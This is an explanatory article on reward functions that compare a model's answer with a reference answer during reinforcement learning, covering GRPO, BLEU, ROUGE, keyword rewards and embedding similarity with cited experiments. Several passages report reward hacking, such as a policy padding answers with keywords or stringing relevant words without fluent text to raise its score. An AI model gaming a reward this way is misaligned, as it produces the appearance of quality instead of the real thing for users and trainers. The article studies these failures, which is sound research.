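# Reference-matching rewards for free-form answers in reinforcement learning

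## How a reward based on a reference answer trains a model

Reference-matching rewards are a way to train language models on questions that no program can grade. The model writes several answers to a question. A scoring rule compares each one with an answer that an expert or a stronger model wrote beforehand, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like those that scored well. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and shifts toward those that earned higher scores. Reinforcement learning had its clearest successes with language models in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result, but much of what people ask language models to do falls outside those two fields.

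### Policy, sampled answer and reference

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. At every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the product of these probabilities along a text is the probability of the whole text. The model therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers to any prompt (the question or instruction it receives). In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. A sampled answer is one drawn at random from the policy during training. The same prompt can produce different sampled answers, and training depends on that variety. A reward is a single number that rates a sampled answer. A reference answer, or reference, is a stored answer to the same prompt, which the sampled answer is compared with.

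The simplest use of a reference is to train on its text directly, which is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The procedure goes through the reference token by token. At each position the model receives the prompt and the reference so far, and a small change to its parameters, the numbers that fix its behavior, raises the probability of the token that comes next in the reference. As Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, points out, the model gets the correct preceding text at every step of this training but not afterward, when it has to continue from its own words. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a policy with parameters $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ on prompt $x$, and $y^*$ for the reference. SFT moves the parameters in the direction

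$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y^* \mid x),$$

the direction that raises the log-probability of the reference fastest.

Reinforcement learning puts the model's own sampled answer $y$ in place of the reference and multiplies by a number $A$ for how good that answer was:

$$A \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that the answer becomes more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that the gradient is the same as in supervised training, except that a reward weights each generated response. In this basic form of the method, the reference no longer appears in the formula. It affects the policy only through $A$, which is a single number for each sampled answer, even when the reference is a full page of expert prose.

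### Tasks with a checker and tasks without

In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained a model on mathematics, code and logic with simple rule-based rewards. For a math problem, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known result. For a programming problem, a compiler could run the model's program against test cases. During training, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

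Checking the final answer works for competition problems because each problem has one correct result, regardless of the reasoning used to reach it. A correct program can be written in many ways, but tests can accept any of them because they check only what the program does when it runs.

Two good explanations of the same thing may share hardly any words, and an explanation can't be run and tested like code. Good summaries of one article differ in what they keep. Medical advice can be correct except for the dosage, and the patient outcome that would show whether it was good is weeks away. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a harmful request, where a good reply should explain the risk, refuse, cite the relevant rule and offer a safer alternative. No single final result represents all of these. DeepSeek-AI also acknowledged that dependable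 rewards are hard to build for tasks such as writing. Where it lacked one, it relied on human annotation and ran reinforcement learning for only hundreds of steps.

Some mathematical answers are also hard to verify with a rule. Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) found in *Crossing the Reward Bridge* that only 60.3% of mathematics questions from real exams had a single-term numerical answer that a rule could verify. Across many subjects, the share was 45.4%. The reference answers in their school mathematics test sets averaged between 34 and 54 words, compared with about one word in the standard benchmarks GSM8K and MATH.

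Tasks without a checker have usually relied on a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and then scores individual answers. Jiang and colleagues object that a reward model needs many human comparisons and that policies learn to exploit its superficial preferences. A stored expert answer seems to avoid both problems, because the grader only has to check whether a new answer matches it. Su and colleagues argue that this is typically easier than judging an answer without a reference, which they say is about as hard as finding the first mistake in the answer. In their tests, two different language models given the reference agreed almost perfectly on which answers were correct, with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) above 0.86 in mathematics and 0.88 in college subjects. However, two models can make the same mistake, and these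 were exam questions, which have a right answer however it is worded.

Outside exams, matching a reference is a less reliable substitute for judging an answer's quality. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) defends such rewards but first raises two objections. Many instructions, especially for creative writing, have no single correct answer, and one reference may not capture helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy at once.

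There are four main ways to compare the sampled answer with the reference. Lexical overlap counts the words and word sequences that the two texts share, as the translation metric BLEU does. Embedding similarity uses a neural network to turn the texts, or their words, into vectors and measures how close the vectors are. An equivalence judge is a language model that receives the question, the reference and the sampled answer and decides whether the two answers agree. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) proposes the fourth way, in which the reward is the probability that the policy itself gives to the reference after writing out its reasoning.

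### One training step

Whichever comparison supplies the scores, the algorithm that uses them is often GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. A raw score means little by itself, since 0.6 may be excellent on a hard prompt and poor on an easy one. Earlier algorithms trained a second large network to estimate what score to expect. GRPO drops that network and samples a group of answers to the same prompt, so that the group's own average serves as the expectation. If the $G$ answers in a group have rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of answer $i$ is

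$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s},$$

where $m$ is the mean of the group's rewards and $s$ is their standard deviation.

Suppose the prompt is "Why does ice float on water?" and the reference answer is "Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it." The policy produces four answers, and a reward that depends heavily on shared words gives them the invented scores below. Their mean is 0.50 and their standard deviation is 0.25.

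| Sampled answer | Score | Score minus mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water shrinks as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it. | 0.85 | +0.35 | +1.4 |
| Water expands when it freezes, which makes ice less dense than liquid water. | 0.55 | +0.05 | +0.2 |
| Ice is less dense than water. | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.2 |
| In ice the molecules lock into an open lattice, so the same weight takes up more room. | 0.15 | −0.35 | −1.4 |

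The update then applies each advantage to every token of its answer. All the tokens in the "shrinks" answer become more probable in their context, including the word that makes it false, and all the tokens in the lattice answer become less probable. To keep the step small, GRPO clips the update, which removes the gain from moving an answer's probability too far at once. It usually also adds a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's probabilities drift from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, though Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning tasks leave this penalty out. Training then repeats the process with the next batch of prompts. The first DeepSeek-R1 model went through 10,400 such steps, each with 32 questions and 16 sampled answers per question.

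Adding 0.1 to all four scores doesn't change the advantages, because they depend only on the differences between scores within a group. A reward that never rises above 0.2 can therefore train a model well if it gives better answers higher scores, and a flaw in the reference that lowers every answer's score by the same amount doesn't affect training.

Dividing by the standard deviation has a drawback, because small differences in score then change the policy as much as large ones, even if the small differences are noise. If the four scores had been 0.535, 0.505, 0.495 and 0.465, the advantages would again have been 1.4, 0.2, −0.2 and −1.4. According to *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), one variant of the algorithm, Dr. GRPO, leaves out the division.

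When all the scores in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that group. This usually happens in the case *F-GRPO* (2026) describes, where the reward is yes-or-no and the policy gets every answer to a prompt right or every answer wrong. Graded scores such as word overlap seldom tie, so they keep producing updates on prompts where a yes-or-no reward would produce none. The value of those updates depends on whether the small differences in score track quality.

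### Where the references come from

Some references described as "expert-written" were in fact written by experts. Su and colleagues used 638,000 college-level exam questions whose answers specialists had written for the exams. The questions were multiple-choice, so the researchers removed the wrong options and kept the right one as the reference. In *General-Reasoner*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead started with about 5 million items from websites such as StackExchange and educational portals. They traced the items back to the original pages and discarded questions with no clearly identifiable human answer. A language model then attempted each remaining question eight times. The researchers dropped questions it always got wrong, which they took to be garbled or incomplete, and questions it always got right, which they considered too easy. About 230,000 questions remained. The filter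 is sensible, but it also discards any question that the human got right and the model always gets wrong.

For longer answers, another model often writes the reference. Of the 50,000 prompts from which Chang and colleagues drew their training data, 45.2% had a human-written reference, and the rest had answers from models such as ChatGPT. Jiang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, rewrite all 100,000 of their references to make their quality consistent. The main reason for using models is cost. Chang and colleagues observe that a good human reference for a complex, open-ended task can be more expensive than a human preference between two answers, which weakens the case against reward models unless a model writes the references.

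A third source of reference answers is existing text. *NaturalReasoning* (2025) describes 2.8 million synthesized questions, 81.68% of which have a reference answer that could be derived from the documents used to pretrain language models. Just over half of the questions have references of ten words or more. These longer references are typically short summaries of the original document or sets of useful clues, so a full and correct answer may well contain information they lack.

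### Good answers unlike the reference, poor answers like it

Whether a reference can stand in for a checker depends on how the reward treats good answers that differ from the reference and poor answers that resemble it. A false negative is a correct answer that the reward rejects or scores low, and a false positive is a wrong answer that it accepts or scores high. For yes-or-no rewards, Gupta and Joshi define the false negative rate as the share of correct answers that get a reward of 0, and the false positive rate as the share of incorrect answers that get a reward of 1.

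The lattice answer about ice is a false negative. It is correct, and arguably more informative than the reference, but it shares few words with it. Ma and colleagues show an equally plain case from practice, in which a rule-based checker marked a model's answer to a physics question wrong because it gave "4.9 N·m" and the reference was "4.9 J", although a joule is a newton-metre. *Verification Mirage* (2026) notes that correct responses in medicine come as full sentences, abbreviations or synonyms, all of which exact matching would reject. Under GRPO, if other answers in the group score higher than the false negative, its advantage is negative and the policy becomes less likely to answer that way again. If every answer in the group gets the same low score, the advantages are all zero and the rewards don't change the policy.

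The "shrinks" answer is a false positive. It differs from the reference by one word, and that word makes it false. GRPO amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including false positives, as Gupta and Joshi remark, so a policy that happens on an easy way to resemble the reference will use it more often. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an evaluation of medical question answering, the models' answers averaged 51.6% on semantic similarity but only 6.2% on a measure of the specific medical terms in them, such as drug names, dosages, symptoms and procedures. The two percentages are on different scales, so the size of the gap means little, and the models weren't being trained on either score. Still, fluent, on-topic answers that lacked most of the clinical detail got about half the maximum similarity score, and training on that score alone would give a policy little incentive to include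 the dosage.

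## Rewarding shared words

Counting the words that a sampled answer shares with its reference takes less compute than any other way of comparing the two. It requires no second model and can take less than a millisecond. A false answer can score far higher than a true one, but several research groups have still trained better models with this method.

### BLEU, ROUGE and edit similarity

Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *Bleu*, introduced the best-known of these measures as an automatic way to evaluate machine translation. BLEU works with n-grams, which are sequences of $n$ consecutive words. For each length from one word to four, the n-gram precision is the share of the n-grams in the sampled answer $y$ that also occur in the reference $y^*$:

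$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(C_y(g),\, C_{y^*}(g)\big)}{\sum_g C_y(g)},$$

where $C_y(g)$ is the number of times the n-gram $g$ occurs in $y$. The minimum in this formula is called clipping. Without it, the answer "the the the the" would get a perfect single-word precision against any reference that contains "the". If the reference contains the word twice, clipping cuts the precision to 2/4.

Precision alone favors short answers, since two words copied from the reference contain no mismatch. BLEU therefore has a brevity penalty. *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives the usual formula, which multiplies the penalty by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

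$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad \text{BP} = \min\big(1,\, e^{1 - r/c}\big),$$

where $c$ is the length of the sampled answer and $r$ the length of the reference. Answers longer than the reference need no penalty of their own, because the extra words already lower the precisions.

Suppose the reference is "The treaty was signed in 1648 and ended the war", and a sampled answer differs only in giving the year as 1658. Nine of its ten words match. Two of its nine word pairs contain the wrong year, as do three of its eight triples and four of its seven four-word sequences, so the precisions are 9/10, 7/9, 5/8 and 3/7. The lengths are equal, so the brevity penalty is 1 and BLEU is about 0.66. A second sampled answer, "Peace came in 1648 when both sides agreed terms", is correct. It shares the word pair "in 1648" with the reference, but no other words and no longer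 sequence. Its precisions for triples and four-word sequences are therefore zero, and because BLEU multiplies the precisions together, the answer scores 0.

Such zeros were rarely a problem in BLEU's original use, because its designers totaled the matches over a whole test set. A reward has to score one answer at a time, so researchers usually smooth the counts. For example, adding 1 to every numerator and denominator raises the correct answer's score to about 0.17 and the wrong answer's to 0.70.

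ROUGE is a family of similar measures for summaries. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, based them on recall, which is the share of the reference's n-grams that occur in the candidate, where BLEU uses the share of the candidate's n-grams that occur in the reference. The variant ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest list of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If that list has $L$ words, recall is $R = L/r$, precision is $P = L/c$, and ROUGE-L combines them as

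$$F = \frac{(1+\beta^2)RP}{R + \beta^2 P},$$

where a larger $\beta$ gives recall more weight. Lin's example has the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one word pair with it, so a count of pairs can't separate them. ROUGE-L with $\beta = 1$ gives them 0.75 and 0.5. The order of the words now counts for something, though the sentence with the roles reversed still gets half the maximum.

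Edit similarity measures how little of one text would have to change to produce the other. A common version is Python's SequenceMatcher. According to the Python documentation, it finds the longest unbroken stretch that the two texts share, then repeats the search on the pieces to the left and right of that stretch. If the matching stretches contain $M$ characters in total, the score is $2M$ divided by the combined length of the two texts.

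| Sampled answer | BLEU | ROUGE-L ($\beta = 1$) | Edit similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The treaty was signed in 1658 and ended the war | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Peace came in 1648 when both sides agreed terms | 0 | 0.21 | 0.45 |

All three measures rank the false answer first. The correct answer's edit similarity of 0.45 is partly luck, since four of the matching characters are the "ed t" that appears in both "agreed terms" and "ended the".

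### How often BLEU agrees with people

Chang and colleagues first tested BLEU as a judge, without using it to train a model. They took about 900 conversations, excluding ties, from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and choose the better one. Other language models wrote references for the same prompts. The researchers then counted how often the person had chosen the answer with the higher BLEU score.

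With five references per prompt, BLEU agreed with people 74.2% of the time. Two reward models, with 8 billion and 27 billion parameters, reached 76.7% and 77.6%. (These figures come from the body of the paper; its introduction gives 75.6% for the larger model, which would put it behind the smaller one.) Always choosing the longer answer reached 65.1%, so much of BLEU's advantage over chance could come from length. Neither BLEU's precisions nor its brevity penalty reached high agreement alone.

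A single reference could be nearly as good as five if the right model wrote it. References from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o gave more than 72% agreement, while those from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a strong model, but its references gave only 69.5%. They were 4.5 times as long as the answers being compared, while Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Across the models that wrote references, agreement fell as this difference in length grew, with a correlation of −0.78. Chang and colleagues suspect that long texts contain so many unmatched n-grams that they drown out the useful ones.

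The matches can carry real information. One prompt asked for the world's population in 2000, in Ukrainian and in English. One response had the higher BLEU partly because its two language headings and the figure 6.1 (billion) matched the reference. In a larger set of 18,219 conversations, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code and did poorly on mathematics and reasoning. Chang and colleagues attribute the poor results mainly to the many ways of writing the same expression, such as $x = 1/2$ and $2x = 1$.

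### Training on BLEU

Chang and colleagues ran three models on a pool of 50,000 prompts, mostly writing tasks, and for each model kept the 5,000 prompts on which its answers had the lowest BLEU. They then trained the models on these prompts with GRPO, using groups of eight answers and BLEU against one reference as the reward. Two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-3B, had received no official instruction training. The third, Llama-3.1-8B, was too weak to start from directly, so the researchers first fine-tuned it on the whole pool.

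The experiments compared BLEU with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, with random numbers as a reward, and with one pass of SFT. The scores below are averages over four instruction-following benchmarks (MT-Bench, two versions of ArenaHard, and WildBench), with GPT-4.1-mini as the grader. The last row gives the scores for the developer's own fully trained version of each model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
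|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not run |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| Developer's version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

BLEU came within 1.3 points of the reward model on the larger Qwen model, fell 2.4 points short on the smaller one and was slightly ahead on Llama. Random rewards produced almost no gain on one Qwen model and a loss on the other, so the BLEU scores must have carried useful information. SFT overtook BLEU on both Qwen models once it ran for as many update steps as GRPO.

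The choice of prompts strongly affected the results. In a smaller experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with 1,000 prompts, training on the hardest prompts led to an average of 45.3, compared with 40.7 for random prompts, 38.8 for those of medium difficulty, and 33.4 for the easiest, which was below the untrained model. Difficulty here was measured only by how few words the model's first attempts shared with the reference. The reward model was less sensitive to difficulty, at least on the Qwen models, where training on the prompts it scored lowest gave about the same results as training on the prompts selected with BLEU.

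Who wrote the references also affected the results. With the same number of hard prompts, the dataset's original references, about half of them written by people, gave the best result.

| References | Average for Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|
| Original dataset | 45.3 |
| Five per prompt, from the dataset and four models | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
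| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |

The reward model scored 44.1 in this setting. Training on Gemini's references barely raised the score above the untrained model's 34.3, even though Gemini ranked highest of these models on Chatbot Arena. The length of its references is a likely reason. They averaged 670 tokens, but the policy could write at most 512 during training, so it couldn't have avoided the brevity penalty on many prompts. Chang and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.34 between a reference writer's agreement with people and the quality of the model trained on its references. They call this moderately strong, but it is very weak evidence because it comes from only five writers.

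Better agreement with people also did not guarantee better training. A mix of BLEU and the reward model had agreed with people more often than either alone, but training with the mix as the reward led to an average of 43.9, lower than with BLEU alone. Requiring the model to reason before answering, with BLEU applied only to the final answer, lowered the average from 45.3 to 38.6.

On WildBench's creative tasks, where a single reference might be expected to hurt most, training on BLEU raised the larger Qwen model's score from 51.3 to 66.7, and training on the reward model raised it to 67.2. The smaller Qwen model scored lower with BLEU than with the reward model (58.4 against 61.5), while Llama scored higher (66.4 against 63.3). These scores rate one answer per prompt, so they do not measure whether a model could still write several different stories from the same prompt.

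To measure factual accuracy, Chang and colleagues used VeriScore, which splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against web search results. The score depends on the share of claims that the search results support and on whether the answer makes enough supported claims.

| Question set | SFT | Reward model | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreshQA | 45.0 | 60.7 | 60.5 |
| LongFact | 81.6 | 87.0 | 89.0 |
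| AskHistorians | 51.4 | 50.5 | 54.2 |

The BLEU-trained model also had the highest share of supported claims on all three sets. This fits the example of the world's population, since an accurate answer will often share names and figures with the reference. However, VeriScore does not check whether a response answers the question correctly. When asked how old the oldest living person was, all three models named Kane Tanaka, who had died in 2022. VeriScore accepted the BLEU-trained model's claims that she was the oldest living person and that she had lived through the First World War, but rejected its claim that she was still alive in October 2023.

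Finally, two people compared 120 pairs of answers from the BLEU-trained and reward-model-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, without knowing which was which. Both were co-authors of the paper but had not seen any outputs before. One judged the BLEU-trained model's answer better or tied in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%, so the second person preferred the other model's answer in 47.5%. Where both had a preference, they agreed only fairly well (Cohen's kappa 0.34). The study makes a large gap in quality unlikely, but it is too small to show that the two models are equal.

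### Matching a programmer's patch

The benchmarks in that work mostly depend on another language model's judgment. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, also used textual similarity as the training reward, but they evaluated the trained model by running code. The model's task was to repair bugs in real software. Such programs are often hard or impossible to run during training, so the usual reward for code, passing tests, was not practical. But GitHub, the main website for sharing code, records millions of bug reports, each with the patch (the set of code changes) a programmer wrote in response, and they used these patches as the references.

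The policy, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, received a bug report and the full text of the relevant files, including some that needed no change. It reasoned about the problem and wrote its edits. If the edits had the wrong format, the reward was −1. Otherwise, the reward was the SequenceMatcher similarity, from 0 to 1, between the policy's patch and the programmer's. Training ran for 1,600 steps of GRPO, each with 32 bugs and 16 attempts per bug.

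The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from projects that the researchers had kept out of training. In the simplest comparison, each model received the right files and made one attempt.

| Model | Correct format | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Starting model, vote over 20 attempts | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| SFT | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| GRPO, patch similarity | 95.6% | 34.8% |

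Much of the improvement over the starting model may come from format alone. Dividing the two columns shows that the starting model fixed 44% of the bugs for which it produced a valid edit, and the trained model 36%, though the starting model's few valid edits were probably on easier bugs. The SFT model is a better comparison because it produced valid edits as often as the trained model did. It fixed about five percentage points fewer bugs. The trained model reached 41.0% with a larger procedure that sampled 500 patches per bug and used tests to choose among them.

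Wei and colleagues also replaced the similarity score with a reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else. The model's formatting improved about as much as before, but it ended up worse at fixing bugs than the model trained with graded similarity. Even at the end of training, the average exact-match reward was close to zero, because programmers' patches vary too much for a model to reproduce one exactly. GRPO makes no update when all sixteen attempts in a group score zero, so this version could teach the model little beyond the format. Graded similarity could still give a higher reward to an attempt that edited the right function than to one that edited the wrong file.

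Training on bugs alone also raised the model's score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 63.2% to 73.7%. Part of this gain again came from formatting. When the graders accepted a second way of marking the final answer, the starting model scored 70.9% and the trained model stayed at 73.7%. The gain on CRUXEval, which tests whether a model can work out what a piece of code does, was harder to attribute to formatting. Accuracy at finding an input that gives a certain output rose from 60.5% to 71.6%.

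Wei and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness as in the treaty example, that comparing text may discourage the policy from exploring patches that work equally well but are written differently. Still, a patch that merely looked like the programmer's would have failed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, so their result is the clearest evidence here that rewarding textual similarity can improve something other than similarity.

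### Choosing which words count

BLEU gives the year in the treaty sentence no more weight than the word "was". In January 2026, Jiang and colleagues tried to reward only the words that matter. Before training, GPT-4o-mini reads each question and lists the points a good answer must cover. For each point, it picks keywords or short phrases from the reference. These make up about 15% of the reference's text.

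During training, a program finds these keywords in the sampled answer and compares their sequence with the one in the reference. Write $K^m_y$ for the keywords of key point $m$ in the order in which they occur in $y$, repeats included. With $M$ key points, the content reward is

$$r_c = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{\text{length of the longest common subsequence of } K^m_y \text{ and } K^m_{y^*}}{\max\big(|K^m_y|,\ |K^m_{y^*}|\big)}.$$

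Each prompt has three references, and each key point is scored against the reference it matches best. A second reward covers style. For each reference, GPT-4o-mini writes three to six small Python functions and assigns each one a weight. The functions check properties such as length, number of paragraphs and use of headings. The total reward is the average of the content and style rewards. Preparing 10,000 prompts cost an estimated $21.36.

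Suppose the treaty reference had two key points: the date, with the keyword "1648", and the means, with the keyword "treaty". The answer with the wrong year would miss the first and match the second, for a content reward of 0.5. The correct answer about peace terms would match the first and miss the second, also for 0.5. This is fairer than BLEU, which gave the wrong answer 0.66 and the correct one 0, but the correct answer still doesn't score higher.

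Jiang and colleagues compared their reward with several others on five benchmarks of open-ended instructions, always using GRPO and 10,000 prompts. The table gives the averages.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 9.6 | 11.6 | 40.9 |
| Random numbers | 11.0 | 12.6 | 12.7 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 39.4 |
| Probability of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 | 43.3 |
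| Checklist graded by GPT-4o-mini | 28.3 | 37.2 | 43.5 |
| Reward model | 28.8 | 37.3 | 44.3 |
| Keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 | 46.3 |

Rewarding both keywords and style gave the best results on all three models, and also beat SFT trained on ten times as many prompts. GPT-4.1-mini graded most of the benchmarks and may favor tidy formatting, which the style checks encourage. But the method also beat the other rewards on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers follow instructions about length, wording and format. When the researchers sampled five answers to each prompt, the answers overlapped about as much as those from the model trained with the reward model.

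On the 3-billion-parameter model, removing the style reward lowered the average from 31.1 to 28.3, and removing the content reward lowered it to 18.1. Another variant kept the keywords but rewarded only the share of them that appeared anywhere in the answer. The policy learned to write very long answers to include as many keywords as possible, and the average fell to 17.8, no better than with no content reward. The original formula makes matches harder to get, because its denominator grows when an answer repeats keywords and its numerator ignores keywords in the wrong order. With that formula and randomly chosen keywords, the average was 27.0, so in this experiment preventing easy matches mattered more than choosing the right keywords.

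Plain BLEU did much worse in Jiang and colleagues' experiments than in Chang and colleagues'. It trailed the reward model by about five points on every model trained, and it left the Llama model slightly worse than before training. The cause is uncertain because the two groups used different benchmarks, references and training settings. The choice of prompts may be one reason, since Jiang and colleagues drew theirs at random, and Chang and colleagues had found BLEU much weaker on random prompts than on hard ones.

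BLEU's speed saves little training time. Chang and colleagues measured it as up to 48 times faster than their smaller reward model, but generating the sampled answers takes up most of a training step. Jiang and colleagues found that a reward model lengthened the whole step by 8.3%, compared with 0.7% for BLEU.

### Why such a crude reward can work

GRPO only compares answers to the same prompt, and word overlap can often rank the better ones higher. Suppose a group contains the reference sentence itself, the copy with the wrong year and the answer about peace terms. Their BLEU scores are 1, 0.66 and 0, which give advantages of about +1.1, +0.3 and −1.3. The correct paraphrase is strongly penalized. But the sentence with 1648 is reinforced more than the copy with 1658, so the policy learns to prefer the correct year when it uses the reference's phrasing.

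On the hard prompts, most comparisons were probably easier than this. Chang and colleagues show a prompt that asked for news headlines about bio-energy, to which the untrained Qwen2.5-7B responded with a question about counting fruit, some Python code and a few words of Korean. Almost any measure of shared words would rank a set of headlines above that. The following explanation is an inference that neither group tested directly. BLEU's mistakes about paraphrases push the policy in different directions on different prompts and partly cancel out, but addressing the question tends to raise the score on all of them, so the policy learns to do that. Easy prompts offer fewer such contrasts, so the answers in a group differ mostly in wording, and GRPO magnifies those differences when it divides by the standard deviation.

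If this is right, the 74.2% agreement with human choices is at best a rough guide to how well BLEU ranks answers within a GRPO group. The pairs that humans judged usually came from two different models, while the answers in a group come from one. As the policy improves, its answers become more alike, and the remaining differences are more often the kind that BLEU scores wrongly.

Much of the gain from BLEU also seems to have come from getting the model to use abilities it already had. When Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B only on mathematics problems, with a reward for the right final answer, its average on open-ended instructions rose from 9.6 to 22.6. Training on open-ended prompts with BLEU raised it only slightly higher, to 23.8. A smaller sign is that after training on BLEU, Qwen2.5-3B began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", though the word appeared in fewer than 1% of the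 references. Chang and colleagues think that GRPO amplified a habit left over from the model's original training.

A strong starting model probably also protects against the worst exploits of BLEU. A string of disconnected phrases from the reference could score well, but a fluent model almost never writes one, and GRPO can only reinforce what the policy samples. Earlier attempts to train on BLEU, mostly in machine translation, had led to unstable training and poor output. Chang and colleagues credit their success to better base models, references and algorithms, but did not test how much each contributed. Their main runs lasted only 1,250 steps, which gave the policy little time to reach exploits that might appear in a longer run.

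## Rewarding similar meaning as measured by embeddings and learned metrics

BLEU scored "Peace came in 1648 when both sides agreed terms" 0 because the sentence shared almost no wording with its reference about the treaty. A reward based on embeddings can give such a paraphrase credit because neural networks tend to map texts with similar meanings to similar vectors.

### Texts as vectors

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that represents a word or a longer text. Older methods gave each word one fixed embedding. Newer networks also use the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different embeddings in "river bank" and "bank account", as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Sentence encoders turn a whole sentence or short passage into a single embedding. They are often trained on pairs of texts that belong together,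 such as a sentence and its translation. Training moves the embeddings of each pair closer together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart.

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors $u$ and $v$ point in the same direction:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}.$$

The simplest embedding reward is the cosine of the angle between the sampled answer's vector and the reference's. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Their lengths don't affect it. For example, (3, 4) and (6, 8) have a cosine of 1, while (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine of 0.96.

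### BERTScore

Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed a comparison word by word. A network such as BERT, an early language model from Google, computes a vector for every token of both texts. Each token of the reference $y^*$ is then paired with the most similar token of the sampled answer $y$, and the average of these similarities is the recall. Precision is the same calculation in the other direction:

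$$R = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_{i \in y^*} \max_{j \in y} \cos(v_i, v_j), \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{j \in y} \max_{i \in y^*} \cos(v_i, v_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose the reference is "people like foreign cars" and the sampled answer is "most consumers prefer imported cars". The table gives invented cosine similarities for each pair of words.

| | people | like | foreign | cars | Best match |
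|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| most | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| consumers | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| prefer | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| imported | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| cars | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The best matches in the rows average 0.76, which is the precision. The best matches in the columns are 0.80, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.95, which average to a recall of 0.85, so $F$ is about 0.80. The two occurrences of "cars" score only 0.95 because their contexts differ. An optional version gives more weight to words that are rare across the references.

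The example adapts one from Zhang and colleagues, in which BLEU scores "people like visiting places abroad" higher than "consumers prefer imported cars". They tested BERTScore on the output of 149 translation systems. For systems translating German into English, its correlation with human scores was 0.999, compared with 0.971 for BLEU. For Turkish into English it did worse than BLEU (0.499 against 0.657), though that comparison covered only five systems. These correlations use scores averaged over whole test sets, where errors on single sentences largely cancel out, so they are weak evidence of how well BERTScore ranks single answers.

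Policies can exploit lexical rewards by producing relevant words without fluent text around them. According to Gehrmann, policies trained on meaning-based scores were much less likely to do this.

### Negations, numbers and names

Sentences on the same topic have similar embedding vectors even when they contradict each other. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives the example "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity". People rated its similarity in meaning to "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" at 0.96 out of 1. Yet eight of nine embedding models scored the original as more similar to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth scored the two equally. One model gave the paraphrase 0.82 and the negation 0.94.

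Cao then used a standard collection of sentence pairs with human similarity ratings. Cao used a program to negate the first sentence of each pair, then checked whether the embedding models placed the original sentence closer to its negation or to the second sentence in the pair.

| Human rating of the pair | Negation closer than the partner sentence |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 (different topics or little in common) | 99.27% |
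| 0.6 to 0.8 (roughly the same meaning) | 51.57% |
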